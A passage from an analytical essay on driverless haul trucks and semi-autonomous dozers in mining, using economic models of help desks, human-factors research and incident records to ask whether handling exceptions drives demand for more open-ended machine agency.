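In 1924 Alfred Sloan of General Motors wrote that routine details never got up to him: "I work fairly hard, but on exceptions." The economist Luis Garicano formally modeled this arrangement in 2000, and *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023) added AI to the model.

In the model, workers meet problems of varying difficulty, solve the ones they know how to solve, and pass the rest up to a more knowledgeable person, the solver. Each request takes some of the solver's time, even if the solver doesn't know the answer. Workers have to ask because the knowledge is tacit, meaning that the solver can't write out instructions beforehand. Nobody can write instructions beforehand for an unforeseen contingency either, so the model fits a control room quite well if trucks take the workers' place.

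One solver can support this many workers:

n = 1 / (h(1 − F(z)))

Here *n* is the span, the number of workers per solver. A worker with knowledge *z* can solve every problem up to difficulty *z*. *F(z)* is the share of problems no harder than *z*, so 1 − *F(z)* is the share the worker passes to the solver. The solver's time per request is *h*, measured as a fraction of the time a worker spends on one problem.

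Suppose that *h* is 0.1 and workers pass up one problem in five. Each worker then uses 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 of a solver, and the span is 50. If a job takes an hour, 50 workers send up ten requests an hour at six minutes each, which fills the solver's hour exactly. (As with the controller near capacity, queues would lead a sensible firm to settle for fewer than 50.)

The formula shows why a help desk can be hard to improve on. If workers improve until they refer only one problem in 50 to a solver, each uses 1/500 of a solver's time. A machine that never needed help would therefore save the firm 1/500 of a solver's salary per worker, plus the cost of waiting. That would fund little development of open-ended agency unless waiting is very expensive or the fleet is enormous.

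How much the workers should know depends on two prices. Let *c* be the cost of giving a worker one more unit of knowledge, and *w* the cost of a solver's time. The firm wants to minimise the combined cost per worker:

cz + wh(1 − F(z))

A firm should keep adding knowledge until *c* = *wh f(z)*, where *f(z)* measures how common problems of difficulty *z* are. At that point, the next bit of knowledge costs as much as the help it would save. A sensible firm teaches the common problems first, so *f(z)* falls as *z* rises.

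If communication gets cheaper (*h* falls), the firm teaches workers to solve fewer problems, so they ask for help more often. If knowledge gets cheaper instead, the firm teaches them to solve rarer problems too, so they ask for help less often. Both changes save the firm money.

The table shows the result for one convenient case, in which problems become exponentially rarer as they get harder and *c* is 2% of *w*. The share passed up is then *c*/(*wh*).

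| | Solver's time per request (*h*) | Problems passed up | Span |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.1 | 20% | 50 |
| Requests take half as long | 0.05 | 40% | 50 |
| Knowledge costs half as much | 0.1 | 10% | 100 |

In the middle row, each request takes half as long, but the solver is exactly as busy as at the start because the firm teaches its workers less and the number of requests doubles. With the same workers as before, the span would have doubled to 100. The firm saves money by employing cheaper workers instead of shrinking the help desk. The exact cancellation depends on the exponential curve and a fixed *w*, so it shouldn't be taken as a forecast.

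For trucks, *c* can be the cost of a new skill or of a better road, since either stops a problem from reaching the controller. Cheap help therefore weakens the case for enveloping as well as for agency. The model is more favourable to agency if progress in AI makes competence very cheap, because it then predicts that machines will handle rarer and rarer problems by themselves. But competence in the model means knowing the answer, so making it cheaper gives the machines more skills without giving them more freedom.

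### When the AI can work without a person

Ide and Talamàs ask what happens when firms can rent AI workers. They call an AI system autonomous if it can do a job by itself as well as advise others, and non-autonomous if it can only advise. This distinction is close to Karnofsky's between agents and tools, and concerns what the system may do more than how long it runs before needing human help. In their model, all AI systems have the same fixed level of knowledge, and computing power is so plentiful that human time is the bottleneck.

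If autonomous AI can solve about as many problems as an ordinary worker, it takes over routine work and moves some people into problem solving. In one of the paper's illustrations, *h* is 0.5 and the AI can solve 42.5% of problems. The span formula then implies that one person can support about 3.5 AI workers. The most knowledgeable people gain because they can apply their expertise across more cheap labour. Unless the AI is good enough, the least knowledgeable lose, because they now compete with it and the best problem solvers have moved to helping the machines.

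If the AI instead knows as much as a solver, some people move back into routine work. The most and least knowledgeable people now both gain, with the least knowledgeable gaining because they get cheap expert help. When AI workers can solve 85% of problems themselves, one person can support about 13 of them.

AI that can only advise helps the least knowledgeable people most, and the most knowledgeable do worse than they would with autonomous AI. Total output is also strictly lower. Some computing power sits idle because there is nobody left to advise and the firm isn't allowed to use it autonomously.

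That last result supports Gwern, because it means firms give up output whenever they restrict AI to advice. But the extra output comes from letting the AI do jobs that already exist. Ide and Talamàs state that their model does not explain where the jobs come from, and that workers, human or AI, only pursue them. None of the AI systems in the model choose their own goals, so the result, like Gwern's economic argument, provides very little evidence about open-ended agency.

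People also continue to work as solvers, handling problems that workers can't. No firm in the model uses AI as both worker and solver, because the AI solver could solve only the problems the AI worker could already solve. Even in a version with so much computing power that everyone less knowledgeable than the AI loses their job, the most knowledgeable people still specialise in the problems it can't solve.

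Two of the model's assumptions limit how far its results apply to mines. The first is that an AI worker that can't solve a problem produces nothing, and some AI systems in the model work without human support on those terms. A stuck truck may also block a ramp, which gives a mine a stronger reason to keep someone available to help. The second and more serious assumption is that the AI's knowledge is fixed from outside, so the model can't show whether firms would pay to increase it, which is the main question in the dispute about bailout costs.

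Ide and Talamàs also distinguish physical machines from software, which matters for enveloping. Makers have to tailor a physical machine to its operating environment, while software runs on general-purpose computers that anyone can rent, so the best model quickly spreads to every use. They cite a comparison in which ChatGPT beat a model trained specially on financial data at several finance tasks, and a survey of about 100 large companies in which 94% used existing general models and 6% were building their own specialised ones. This evidence counts against expecting thousands of separately trained narrow models, but it counts less against Drexler's argument that a system can have broad knowledge of the world and still have a tightly limited task.

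### The hardest cases and the least practice

The span formula treats *h*, the time the solver spends on each problem, as a constant. It therefore leaves out a weakness of the help desk, which is that problems can take longer to solve as more kinds of them arise.

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge studied people who supervised automated process plants, with some examples from aircraft. She observed that designers often regard operators as unreliable and try to remove them, but leave them the tasks the designers couldn't work out how to automate. Operators end up with an arbitrary collection of difficult jobs and little support for doing them.

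The operator also gets worse at those jobs. Experienced operators can bring a process to a new level smoothly with very few actions, while inexperienced ones overshoot and correct. An experienced operator who has spent a year watching a screen may now be inexperienced again. A takeover usually means something has gone wrong, so it requires more skill than normal running. Knowledge also fades, because people easily recall only what they use often. Bainbridge reports a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would never acquire.

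A person who gets a sudden call for help also has to work out what is going on. Operators who ran a plant by hand would sometimes come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but a person called suddenly has no such chance. Watching continuously doesn't solve the problem, since even highly motivated people can't keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. Making them write a log doesn't help much either, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

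Suppose the 20% of problems that workers pass up in the earlier example consist of easy ones, which make up 15% of all problems and take the solver 0.05 each, and hard ones, which make up 5% and take 0.25 each. The average is still 0.1 and the span is still 50. If engineers automate all the easy problems, requests fall by three-quarters. The span rises only to 80, not the 200 given by the formula with a constant *h*, because the remaining requests are the slow ones. If the solver is also out of practice and takes 60% longer on each of them, the span falls back to 50, and automating the easy problems has saved no solver time.

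This could support the case for open-ended agency. If people become slower and less reliable at handling unusual cases as machines get better at ordinary ones, a machine that could handle the unusual cases itself starts to look attractive. Bainbridge doesn't draw that conclusion, and two of her qualifications apply fairly well to mines.

Bainbridge says that where shutting down is simple and cheap, the system should do it automatically. The worst problems arise with systems such as an aircraft in flight, which has to be stabilised before anyone can work out what happened. A haul truck can stop, so the controller usually has minutes to do this, though those minutes cost money. Operators who deal with frequent alarms also get plenty of practice in their normal work. A controller near capacity is therefore less likely to lose skill than one at a mine where the trucks hardly ever stop. Bainbridge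 says the most successful systems may need the greatest investment in training.

She recommends practice, either with hands-on control briefly in each shift or on a simulator. Nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so the training has to cover general strategies more than specific responses. She thinks relying on written procedures for unfamiliar events is inadequate, because procedures can't cover everything and the operator is there to fill the gaps. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) extends this point to training, procedures and design in general. Engineers tend to treat variation in how people work as a fault to control, although most of their own solutions would fail without it. The improvised recoveries at Pascoe's mine are a fair example.

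Simulator practice for controllers costs little compared with a research programme. An hour a week is 2.5% of a 40-hour week, and it helps with every truck the controller monitors.

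## What human help costs a mine

The dispute over agency depends partly on what it costs a mine to rescue a stuck truck. The mine pays wages for the rescue and loses haulage while trucks wait, and anyone who has to walk up to a stopped truck is at risk. Researchers have documented the workload and the accidents in some detail. The lost haulage may well be the largest cost, but it is much harder to measure.

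### Twenty-five trucks to a controller

Haight and Burgess-Limerick quote a controller from Pascoe's doctoral thesis, *An Evaluation of Driverless Haul Truck Incidents on a Mine Site* (2020), who called the job "relentless". A mine with drivers, the controller said, had 40 people in cabs who could think about a problem and deal with it themselves. The controller now looked after 25 trucks on average, with the help of one builder.

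Those drivers coordinated a lot without being asked. *Haul Truck Automation* (Pascoe, McGough and Jansz, 2022) describes how a driver would call the control room when a crusher was unavailable and ask to tip at a stockpile instead. Drivers further back would see the queue and ask to go to another crusher. With no drivers in the queue, the controller has to notice these problems.

The figure of 25 applies only to haul trucks. Haight and Burgess-Limerick report that one person at the Northparkes mine in New South Wales could run four semi-autonomous underground loaders, but that four proved too tiring and three worked best. The operators there fill every bucket by remote control, so each loader needs them on every trip, whereas a haul truck needs a controller mainly when something goes wrong.

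Chirgwin (2021), in *Skills development and training of future workers in mining automation control rooms*, studied seven control rooms at four Australian mining companies over six years, some running driverless fleets and others staffed ones. She had worked on a manufacturer's first Australian driverless fleet, and six years later she spent five months as a controller in the same site's control room, by then in a city. She also spoke informally with more than 100 people in the industry. Chirgwin acknowledges that being so close to the job could bias her, and she checked her observations against interviews, company audits and other research. Her closeness also helped, because the control rooms had looked orderly to her until she did the work herself.

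Controllers in on-site control rooms often arrived before the production crews and stayed past the end of their 12-hour shifts. Some went six hours, and sometimes the whole shift, without a break, even for the toilet. Several fell asleep at their desks, although their employers provided sleep pods. Of 50 controllers, 38 reported health problems ranging from migraines to diabetes, though Chirgwin says she has no direct evidence that the work caused them. Several who had run both kinds of fleet had expected automation to make the job easier but found that it made the job harder. Most controllers still said they liked their job.

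Chirgwin also listed 232 tasks involved in running a mining fleet and recorded who was responsible for each. Controllers were responsible for 52, and the next busiest role for 17.

Much of this work has nothing to do with rescuing trucks. All the controllers she interviewed had to write their shift reports by hand, although the fleet software could capture plenty of data automatically. Companies also had controllers monitor new systems for tyres, fuel, weather and even creek levels. A mine could relieve its controllers of these tasks without changing the trucks. The exhaustion shows that controllers are short of time, but exceptions may account for only part of the shortage.

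Haight and Burgess-Limerick, who visited ten mines in four countries, describe a vicious circle in which driverless fleets grew faster than the supply of trained controllers, so the existing controllers took on more work and some burned out. An experienced Australian trainer told them that "burn-out is a big thing". But their account of missed breaks comes from Chirgwin and their figure of 25 trucks from Pascoe. Burgess-Limerick, Horberry and colleagues (2024) rely on the same two researchers in *Human Aspects of Automation and New Technology in Mining*, so there is less independent evidence on workload than the number of publications suggests.

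Chirgwin found that companies often refused to release controllers for training because they didn't want to lose production. This is indirect evidence that managers consider an hour without a controller expensive. These refusals also prolong the shortage.

### Fifty-three incidents and many more stops

The Western Australian regulator publishes short summaries of mining incidents. Haight and Burgess-Limerick found 53 that involved driverless trucks between January 2010 and May 2021 and describe most of them by cause.

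| What happened | Summaries |
|---|---|
| A staffed vehicle entered a driverless truck's permission line | 18, including 7 collisions |
| A truck lost traction on a wet road | 10 |
| A mechanical or electrical part failed | 10 |
| Someone was driving the truck by hand | 3 |
| Other events, each described individually | 6 |
| No category given | About 6 |

The last row is what remains if none of the categories overlap.

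One of the seven collisions happened at Jimblebar in 2014, when a driverless truck turned into the path of a water cart. The cart had a screen for following the truck's path, but WorkSafe Western Australia found that the driver was not fully aware of where the truck was going. Screens were also involved in several near misses. One driver was zooming out to find a truck's permission line when the truck turned toward the vehicle, and another was looking at a screen mounted between the front seats. A third driver went through an intersection, passed less than 10 metres from a braking truck and never reported it. Haight and Burgess-Limerick suspect that this driver trusted the truck to stop.

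The trucks that lost traction could not detect that the road was wet. They rely on people to set lower speeds, and Pascoe, McGough and Jansz note that if nobody does, a truck may slide out of its lane several times on the same road. Haight and Burgess-Limerick don't know whether driverless trucks slide more often than staffed ones, but they think an alert, experienced driver would probably notice the water and slow down.

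WorkSafe Western Australia's *Reportable incidents* describes vehicle incidents that could have killed or seriously injured someone, so it doesn't measure how often trucks need help. A truck that waits ten minutes in front of a tumbleweed, for example, usually endangers nobody. The 53 summaries average fewer than five a year for the whole state, while the controller in the earlier queue example, at 24 exceptions an hour, would deal with 53 in a little over two hours. Some of the summaries don't concern exceptions at all, such as one about a truck struck by lightning.

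A mine's internal records include smaller events, but they have much the same gap. *From truck driver awareness to obstacle detection* (Pascoe, McGough and Jansz, 2022) analysed 998 truck incidents at a mine that Haight and Burgess-Limerick identify as Jimblebar. The incidents date from the 2014 to the 2018 financial year, while the mine was replacing drivers with driverless trucks. Driverless trucks were involved in 432 of the incidents, and in 190 of those a truck left its lane. Some trucks lost their network connection and braked at once, and others slid after suddenly detecting an object. The trucks' standard response to trouble can therefore cause an incident.

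Staff recorded only 14 of the 432 incidents as a truck identifying an object and stopping suddenly. Trucks must have stopped for objects more often than that over several years, because one of Pascoe's interviewees described whole nights of such stops. Presumably staff cleared most of them without filing a report.

Pascoe first searched the database for health and safety incidents but couldn't find some that the researchers already knew about. Staff had filed a significant share of the driverless incidents as "financial" instead. Anyone who compares the safety of driverless and staffed trucks using only the safety category could therefore miss many of the driverless incidents.

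To calculate what human help costs, a mine would need to know how many times an hour each truck needs help, how long each stop takes to clear, and how many tonnes the waiting trucks would have moved. Fleet software could probably supply these numbers, but incident reports can't, because staff don't report routine stops.

Chirgwin observed that controllers of driverless fleets had to act every few minutes, which gives a rough idea of how often trucks need help. If a controller acts every three minutes, or 20 times an hour, and every action is a bailout, each of 25 trucks would need help once every 75 minutes. The real interval is probably longer, because many of the actions were radio calls and other routine work. This is a guess based on an imprecise phrase, and a week of data from one mine's fleet software would give a much better estimate.

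### When the rescue creates the danger

A bailout can put people at risk. In the December 2019 near miss described earlier, two stopped trucks started moving as workers were boarding them. The workers were there only because the trucks needed a bailout, and the trucks moved because staff had switched off a nearby vehicle as part of the recovery.

The staff wrongly believed that the trucks had lost their network connection, and the first public summary repeated the mistake. WorkSafe Western Australia's *Significant Incident Report No. 286* (2021) corrected it. Anyone who used the early summary to sort exceptions by cause would have misclassified this one.

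The regulator's recommendations mostly concern the rescue. It advises mines to define the states in which a truck is safe to approach and to make sure that people in the field can recognise them. It also advises them to consider moving stopped trucks by remote control or with a "follow me" function, which could spare workers from boarding. The regulator listed a network with limited backup and the ability of staff to override critical safety controls among the contributing causes. The trucks also had no way to detect a person about to board.

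The 2018 ramp collision described earlier also happened during a recovery. In both cases, the truck was harmless while it stood still, and trying to get it moving again put people in danger.

Staff who help remotely can't be run over, but they can make mistakes. Pascoe and colleagues describe trucks that stopped when they detected an earth bank missing from the digital map. The path could look clear to a technician, and once someone overrode the stop, the truck reversed over the bank. Trucks also tipped at the crusher on a red light, because controllers sometimes had to tip them remotely and check the light themselves. Haight and Burgess-Limerick heard of a software error that let a controller bypass a safety lock and tip a load into a closed crusher.

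Mistakes like these are a risk when a mine tries to cut the cost of human help. If it halves the length of its bailouts by having controllers clear stops faster, they have less chance to notice that a truck stopped for a good reason. Better cameras or clearer displays could save time without this drawback.

### How much safer the mines became

Driverless trucks have nevertheless made mines considerably safer overall. Rio Tinto reported about 0.27 collision near misses per million truck hours at its driverless sites and 2.76 at its staffed ones. Haight and Burgess-Limerick, who reproduce the figures, caution that most of the driverless sites are in Australia, so other differences between Australian and foreign mines may explain part of the gap. BHP was also comparing different mines when it reported 75% fewer collision incidents at Jimblebar than at its mines without driverless trucks.

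Jimblebar's records should give a fairer comparison because they cover one mine before and after it switched to driverless trucks, but published results differ widely. The abstract of Pascoe and colleagues' paper gives 968 incidents per million hours for staffed trucks and 866 for driverless ones, a difference of about 11%. Haight and Burgess-Limerick cite the same paper but report a fall from 590 to 51, or more than 90%.

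Both results are in the full paper, published in the World Safety Journal (2022). The 968 and 866 are averages for each type of truck over the whole period, while the fall from 590 to 51 is for all the mine's trucks together, year by year.

| Financial year | Incidents per million hours, all trucks |
|---|---|
| 2014 | 589.1 |
| 2015 | 857.9 |
| 2016 | 723.6 |
| 2017 | 540.0 |
| 2018 | 51.0 |

The driverless average includes the early years, when the mine's staff were still learning to use the system. The rate could therefore have been low by the end of the period even if the average was high.

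But the two sets of figures are still inconsistent. Pascoe and colleagues give an average of 921.4 for the whole site, which is higher than the figure for any single year and so can't be an average of the yearly figures. The incident counts and the rates for the two types of truck imply about 1.08 million hours of driving. Even if every year had been as bad as 2015, that many hours would have produced about 930 incidents, but the paper counts 998. The two calculations must have used different hours or different incidents. A tenfold drop in a single year also suggests that something besides safety changed, perhaps how staff reported incidents. The fall is probably real, but neither 11% nor 91% is a reliable estimate of its size.

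The kinds of incident changed more clearly than the rate. Of 566 incidents with staffed trucks, 136 were injuries to drivers, many of them to backs, shoulders and necks. These injuries disappear when nobody is in the cab, though the 432 driverless incidents included three injuries to technicians.

Incident rates also depend heavily on what a company counts. Jimblebar recorded 135 driverless incidents in which the system detected a possible collision with another machine. Over roughly half a million driverless hours, that is about 270 per million hours, a thousand times Rio Tinto's rate for near misses. The two companies were counting different events, so the gap surely doesn't mean that Jimblebar was a thousand times more dangerous. Rio Tinto's figures are therefore useful for little beyond comparing its own sites.

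Safety is a strong reason for mines to take drivers out of trucks, and they may accept many stops in return. It is a much weaker reason to make the trucks more open-ended, because even a driverless truck that often needs help removes most of the risk to drivers. The people still at risk include those who recover trucks on foot, and a more reliable network or remote-controlled recovery would also make them safer.

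### Wages and waiting trucks

Automation saves mines a great deal of driving labour. In 2026, Rio Tinto advertised for a supervisor to lead up to 20 controllers in Perth and whose duties included responding to exceptions. The roster was three day shifts, three night shifts, then six days off. If shifts last 12 hours and everyone works this roster, a mine needs four people to keep one post filled around the clock, before allowing for leave and training.

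| For 25 trucks | Posts | People employed |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers | 25 | 100 |
| Controller | 1 | 4 |
| Builder | 1 | 4 |

On these assumptions, eight people replace 100 drivers. The eight don't include the extra staff who maintain the network and sensors and recover trucks. If these jobs took another 32 people, enough to fill eight posts, and the mine paid all 40 people twice a driver's wage, it would still spend a fifth less than it did on drivers.

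The same arithmetic weakens the case that controllers' wages push companies toward open-ended agency. Replacing the drivers removed 100 jobs, but replacing the controllers too would remove at most four more. It might remove fewer, because controllers have plenty of other work.

The savings are harder to find in companies' total staff numbers. Mining companies generally told Haight and Burgess-Limerick that automation had caused no redundancies, and overall employee numbers did not commonly fall. Companies do have an interest in saying that nobody lost a job. Some drivers moved to other jobs, and mines hired more specialists in electronics, sensors and software. In an earlier presentation, *Mining Automation* (2022), the same two researchers went further and said that automation needs more people to oversee it. Chirgwin likewise found that control rooms for driverless fleets had more staff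 than those for staffed fleets. Mines may have used the spare labour to expand, in which case the saving would appear as more ore per worker.

Haight and Burgess-Limerick conclude that the cost savings and productivity gains the industry expected from driverless trucks appear to have materialised. But business cases can omit costs. Chirgwin examined one from 2017 that described a team of control room operators as a key component. It budgeted for planning, installation and change management, but didn't mention the cost of training the operators.

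Driverless trucks also make work harder for people outside the control room. A water cart operator told Haight and Burgess-Limerick that the roads had become rougher since the trucks arrived, and suggested varying the trucks' paths so that they don't wear "tram tracks" into the road. Excavator operators may have to load almost without pause. Mines also put considerable effort into testing each software update before installing it, partly because manufacturers tell them little about what has changed.

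The largest gain is probably that machines without operators don't take breaks. At Anglo American's Los Bronces mine, a drill operator had an hour for lunch and spent perhaps 30 minutes travelling each way, so the drill was idle for about 17% of a 12-hour shift. In the queue example, a controller with 24 exceptions an hour had an average of 4 of 25 trucks idle, or 16%. An overloaded control room could therefore waste about as much machine time as automation saves. The saving is probably smaller for trucks, since a relief driver can keep a truck running over lunch.

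If waiting trucks are that expensive, mines should be hiring more controllers. In the queue example, a second controller got nearly three more trucks moving, and those trucks could probably earn more than the post costs. Yet Chirgwin found control rooms with nobody to cover a lunch break. Real exceptions may delay fewer trucks than the example assumes, and managers may not see the cost if nobody adds up the minutes trucks spend waiting. Haight and Burgess-Limerick's account suggests a simpler explanation, that companies want more controllers but can't find them.

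A shortage of trained people is usually temporary. Some experienced controllers in Chirgwin's study waited two or three months for training from the manufacturer, and a mine can shorten that wait much faster than it can develop a truck with open-ended agency. But if controllers keep burning out as quickly as companies train new ones, higher wages alone won't fill the posts, and a truck that needs less help will be worth more to a mine than the savings on controllers' salaries.

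## How mine developers responded to exceptions

Mines dealt with most exceptions by changing the site, its rules or its workers' tasks, while manufacturers added a few specific capabilities to the trucks. There is little sign that the trucks or dispatch programs now in use have more freedom to set their own goals. Some newer systems would rely much less on a carefully prepared site, but companies have announced more of them than they have deployed.

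### Rain at Jimblebar

In March 2019, heavy rain moved quickly across BHP's Jimblebar mine. An empty driverless truck lost traction and slid into the path of a loaded one. When they collided, the empty truck was travelling at about 14 km/h and the loaded truck at 27 km/h, according to AMSJ's *WA regulator examining autonomous truck incident*. Nobody was hurt.

The mine relied on people to set speed zones and traction limits on wet roads. BHP told the regulator that it had not restricted speeds that day because the weather changed suddenly.

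Haight and Burgess-Limerick report that wet-road slides made up 27% of the driverless truck incidents in Jimblebar's records for the 2014 to 2018 financial years. The mine knew that rain was a problem and had a response to it, but someone had to notice the rain and act before a truck slid. Drivers used to do this themselves, and warned one another about bad stretches of road.

Braking is a safe response to most problems, but it may not help a truck that is already sliding. In July 2017, a driverless truck lost its grip at 47 km/h on a ramp that someone had probably overwatered. It slowed to 9 km/h and stayed in its lane, then drifted off its programmed path. This triggered the hardest braking, and the truck slid into an earth bank. Engineers concluded from its data that it had operated as designed. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues question whether emergency braking was the best response in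 slides like this one. In another slide, in 2018, a truck spun about 90 degrees and rolled onto its side.

After the Jimblebar collision, the regulator issued an improvement notice that required BHP to have adequate controls in place while it investigated. It is less clear what BHP then changed. The industry website Open Autonomy says that engineers adjusted the trucks' control settings and that the collision led to a rethink of wet-weather rules. But it gives no source, and it says both trucks lost traction, whereas the regulator said this only of the empty one. Mining Technology's *Two autonomous trucks collide in heavy rain at BHP's Jimblebar hub* pointed out that the state's code of practice gave almost no guidance on heavy rain beyond a general line on suspending work in bad weather.

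A speed zone changes the workplace and works only if a person applies it in time, while new control settings improve something the truck can already do. Neither gives the truck more freedom, and neither ended the problem across the industry. In February 2020, after rain at another open pit in Western Australia (the public summary doesn't name the mine), a driverless truck ran into the back of another on a ramp.

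The obvious remedy is a truck that can tell how slippery the road is. Kirsch, Schultz and Wallstedt (2022) patented one version for Caterpillar. *System and method for avoiding contact between autonomous and manned vehicles* describes a control system that estimates the friction of the ground and plots the paths of nearby vehicles, to prevent a collision if one loses traction. The patent doesn't show that anyone sells the system, but the automation company ASI claims that its products do something similar. In ASI's *Autonomous mining is ready for oil sands*, an employee says that its trucks detect road conditions and change their behaviour within milliseconds.

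If that claim holds up in a storm like Jimblebar's, the skill would work better than either a faster controller or a better rulebook, because nobody would have to notice the rain first. The truck's task would remain as narrow as before, since choosing a lower speed on a wet ramp is still part of driving ore to a crusher.

### Objects, networks, other vehicles and maps

The table classifies the main responses to the five most common sources of exceptions.

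| Source of exceptions | Main responses | Kind of response |
|---|---|---|
| Wet roads | Speed zones and traction limits set by people | Workplace, with human help |
| Unidentified objects | Better roads, clearing some stops from a screen | Workplace, cheaper help |
| Lost network | Stronger coverage, remote recovery | Workplace, cheaper help |
| Staffed vehicles | Position broadcasting, separate areas, escorts | Workplace |
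| Changed maps | Frequent surveys, stricter release of new roads | Workplace |

Suncor, which mines oil sands in Canada, couldn't rely only on adapting its site to driverless trucks, because it couldn't change the climate. Until it began looking at the trucks in about 2013, they had worked only in deserts, according to a Suncor executive quoted in E&MJ. Suncor's site gets at least ten times as much rain and snow, its temperatures range over about 78°C, and the ground softens in summer. The company therefore had the manufacturers test their trucks in all four seasons, and it used water trucks to make ice rinks and mud puddles for them.

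On soft roads, trucks that followed exactly the same path every time dug themselves into deeper and deeper ruts. Suncor and the manufacturer developed software that lets each truck vary its path slightly, as a driver would. Suncor was also redesigning its haul roads to suit the trucks. With this added skill and the changes to the roads, the trucks' operating domain grew to include a subarctic mine, but their task stayed the same.

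Another mine found no affordable way to adapt either the site or the machine. Haight and Burgess-Limerick visited an underground mine with a spiral main entry and tight turns onto each level. Human operators would force a loader around a corner, sometimes scraping the wall. The automated loaders stopped whenever they got too close to the wall, and the mine abandoned the project.

A fifth response is to go back to human drivers. Mines may do this where neither site changes nor specific skills are enough, and they then disappear from the record of driverless mines. This biases the evidence, because the mines that remain make site changes and specific skills look sufficient more often than they are.

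Networks caused a different problem. In February 2019, a reversing truck at Fortescue's Christmas Creek mine stopped when it lost its wireless link. When the link came back, the truck's laser sensor detected a parked truck behind it. The truck stayed still at first, but then reversed into the parked truck. Fortescue's chief executive said the autonomous system hadn't failed, but Burgess-Limerick and colleagues think something must have gone wrong with communications. Stronger coverage, which WorkSafe WA recommended after the later near miss with two boarding workers, reduces how often trucks have to recover from a lost link.

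Developers usually made the position of every staffed vehicle visible to the system. A vehicle without tracking equipment could enter only behind an escort that had it. This worked until one escort broke down, leaving the vehicle it was escorting with less protection.

Extra flexibility in the trucks sometimes created new problems for the people around them. At Jimblebar, the system could generate a new lane on the other side of an excavator. This was useful, but dozer operators cleaning up around the excavator could suddenly find a lane running through their work area if they weren't watching their screens. Clean-up machines had the most incidents of any staffed equipment. Pascoe and colleagues, quoted by Haight and Burgess-Limerick, wrote that the trucks effectively "sneak up" on them.

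A truck that can choose among more actions is harder for people nearby to predict, a drawback that the economic arguments for agency mostly leave out. If the mine then needs more training, wider gaps between vehicles or more stops, it loses some of the benefit of that flexibility.

Mines usually have people update the maps' routes and boundaries every day because the ground keeps changing. A mining consultant gave E&MJ the example of a stockpile where trucks dump on Monday. On Tuesday, the mine closes it and digs part of it away. If the stockpile reopens on Wednesday and nobody has surveyed the new edge, a truck could drive off it. After the 2014 water cart collision, the regulator criticised how the mine planned and assigned roads in its control system, rather than the truck's inability to detect that the map didn't match the ground.

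### The dozer in slot 16

A collision at the Wilpinjong coal mine in New South Wales in May 2019 shows how persistently a very narrow machine can pursue a target. The mine used semi-autonomous dozers to push waste rock along parallel strips called slots. An operator in a trailer drove the first push in each slot by remote control. The dozer then repeated the job by itself for up to 12 passes, after which the operator had to reconnect before it could continue.

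That afternoon, a trainee operator working under an instructor was supervising three dozers. A 120-tonne excavator was clearing loose rock from the wall behind the slots. Its driver thought all the dozers had moved to the southern end of the area, but one was still working in slot 16. The bank of earth that should have separated the two machines had a gap in it. A damaged sensor had disabled the excavator's own tracking system, so neither the dozers nor the operator had its location.

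The excavator moved into slot 16 as the dozer was reversing at about 7 km/h. According to the NSW Resources Regulator's *Collision between semi-autonomous dozer and an excavator* (2019), the dozer pushed the excavator about 1.5 metres sideways into the base of the wall. It then kept reversing toward its programmed GPS coordinates, hitting the excavator several more times. After the dozer's tracks had slipped for five seconds, the system registered a fault and stopped it, about 14 seconds after the first contact.

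The driver was unhurt but needed help to get out, because the collision had damaged the ladder. An earlier notice, the NSW Resources Regulator's *Collision between semi-autonomous dozer and manned excavator* (2019), says the driver tried to radio the operator but couldn't get through, and had no other way to stop the dozer. The operator was busy bailing out a different dozer that had stopped.

The dozer kept carrying out the same command, and the excavator happened to be in the way. It didn't identify the excavator, look for another route or form any sub-goal. Someone watching from the pit might well have said that the dozer wanted to get to the back of the slot, but Soares's behaviourist sense of wanting also involves recognising what has gone wrong and finding a way past it, as his wrench-remover does. A machine can therefore keep pushing toward a target, against resistance and at some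 danger to people, without any open-ended agency.

The limit of 12 passes didn't help either. It capped the dozer's autonomy, but a single pass was enough for a collision.

The mine responded by fitting the excavator with equipment that shares its position with the dozers. A dozer triggers an alert when it comes within 25 metres of the excavator and stops if it comes within 20 metres. At 7 km/h, a dozer would take about ten seconds to cover 20 metres. Everyone who enters the area must now carry a portable device that stops every semi-autonomous dozer within 400 metres. The mine also requires at least two slots between a staffed machine and an active dozer, and has given the control room a dedicated screen for the overhead camera.

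The automatic stop is a specific skill, though it depends on equipment aboard the other machine. The portable device lets people intervene much faster. Both make the dozer easier to interrupt without giving it more freedom. The mine also no longer needs the banks of earth, which people had to keep rebuilding, because a digital boundary that moves with the excavator has replaced them.

The mine's earlier risk assessment had listed collision avoidance as a possible safeguard, but the mine had decided it wasn't reasonably practicable. It installed the system after the accident, so the technology was probably feasible before then.

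### Mixed traffic and whole fleets

Mines that let driverless trucks share roads with staffed trucks provide the best evidence that driverless trucks can work without a tightly controlled site. Most early adopters kept the two apart, but Haight and Burgess-Limerick found that newer installations often mix them. One mine is mixing them while it converts 82 trucks, partly because its haul routes are too complicated for two separate fleets.

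*Autonomous mining's next challenge* (Cooper, 2026) reports a statement by the manufacturer CiDi that 56 of its driverless trucks worked in mixed traffic with about 500 staffed vehicles at a coal mine in north-west China. Only about one vehicle in ten was driverless, so the mine is unlikely to have designed its traffic around them. However, CiDi is describing its own product, and the number of trucks doesn't measure how often they needed help.

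Mixing staffed and driverless trucks also gives up less control over the workplace than it seems to. At the mine with 82 trucks, the system treats each staffed truck as another driverless one, which presumably requires the staffed trucks to report their positions. The mine has replaced separate roads with shared data, but it still controls who enters and what they carry. I would count handling mixed traffic as a skill that lets the mine relax part of that control, and as no evidence of wider goals.

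Software that coordinates a whole fleet is harder to classify. CiDi's MetaMine system combines driverless trucks with central dispatch, and the company reports seven sites with more than 100 driverless trucks each, the largest with 220. Its chief executive, Albert Hu, told Cooper that a mining system, unlike a driverless car, has to make good decisions for a whole fleet. It must plan around traffic jams and broken-down machines, and it may need to stagger charging where electric trucks share too few chargers.

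Rerouting 200 trucks around a breakdown is the sort of job a good supervisor does, and it affects far more of the mine than steering one truck does. But the software still chooses only among routes, queues and charging times, and staff still decide what the fleet is for. It would be much closer to open-ended agency if it could also cancel maintenance, hire a contractor or redesign the ramp, but Cooper's article contains no evidence that it can.

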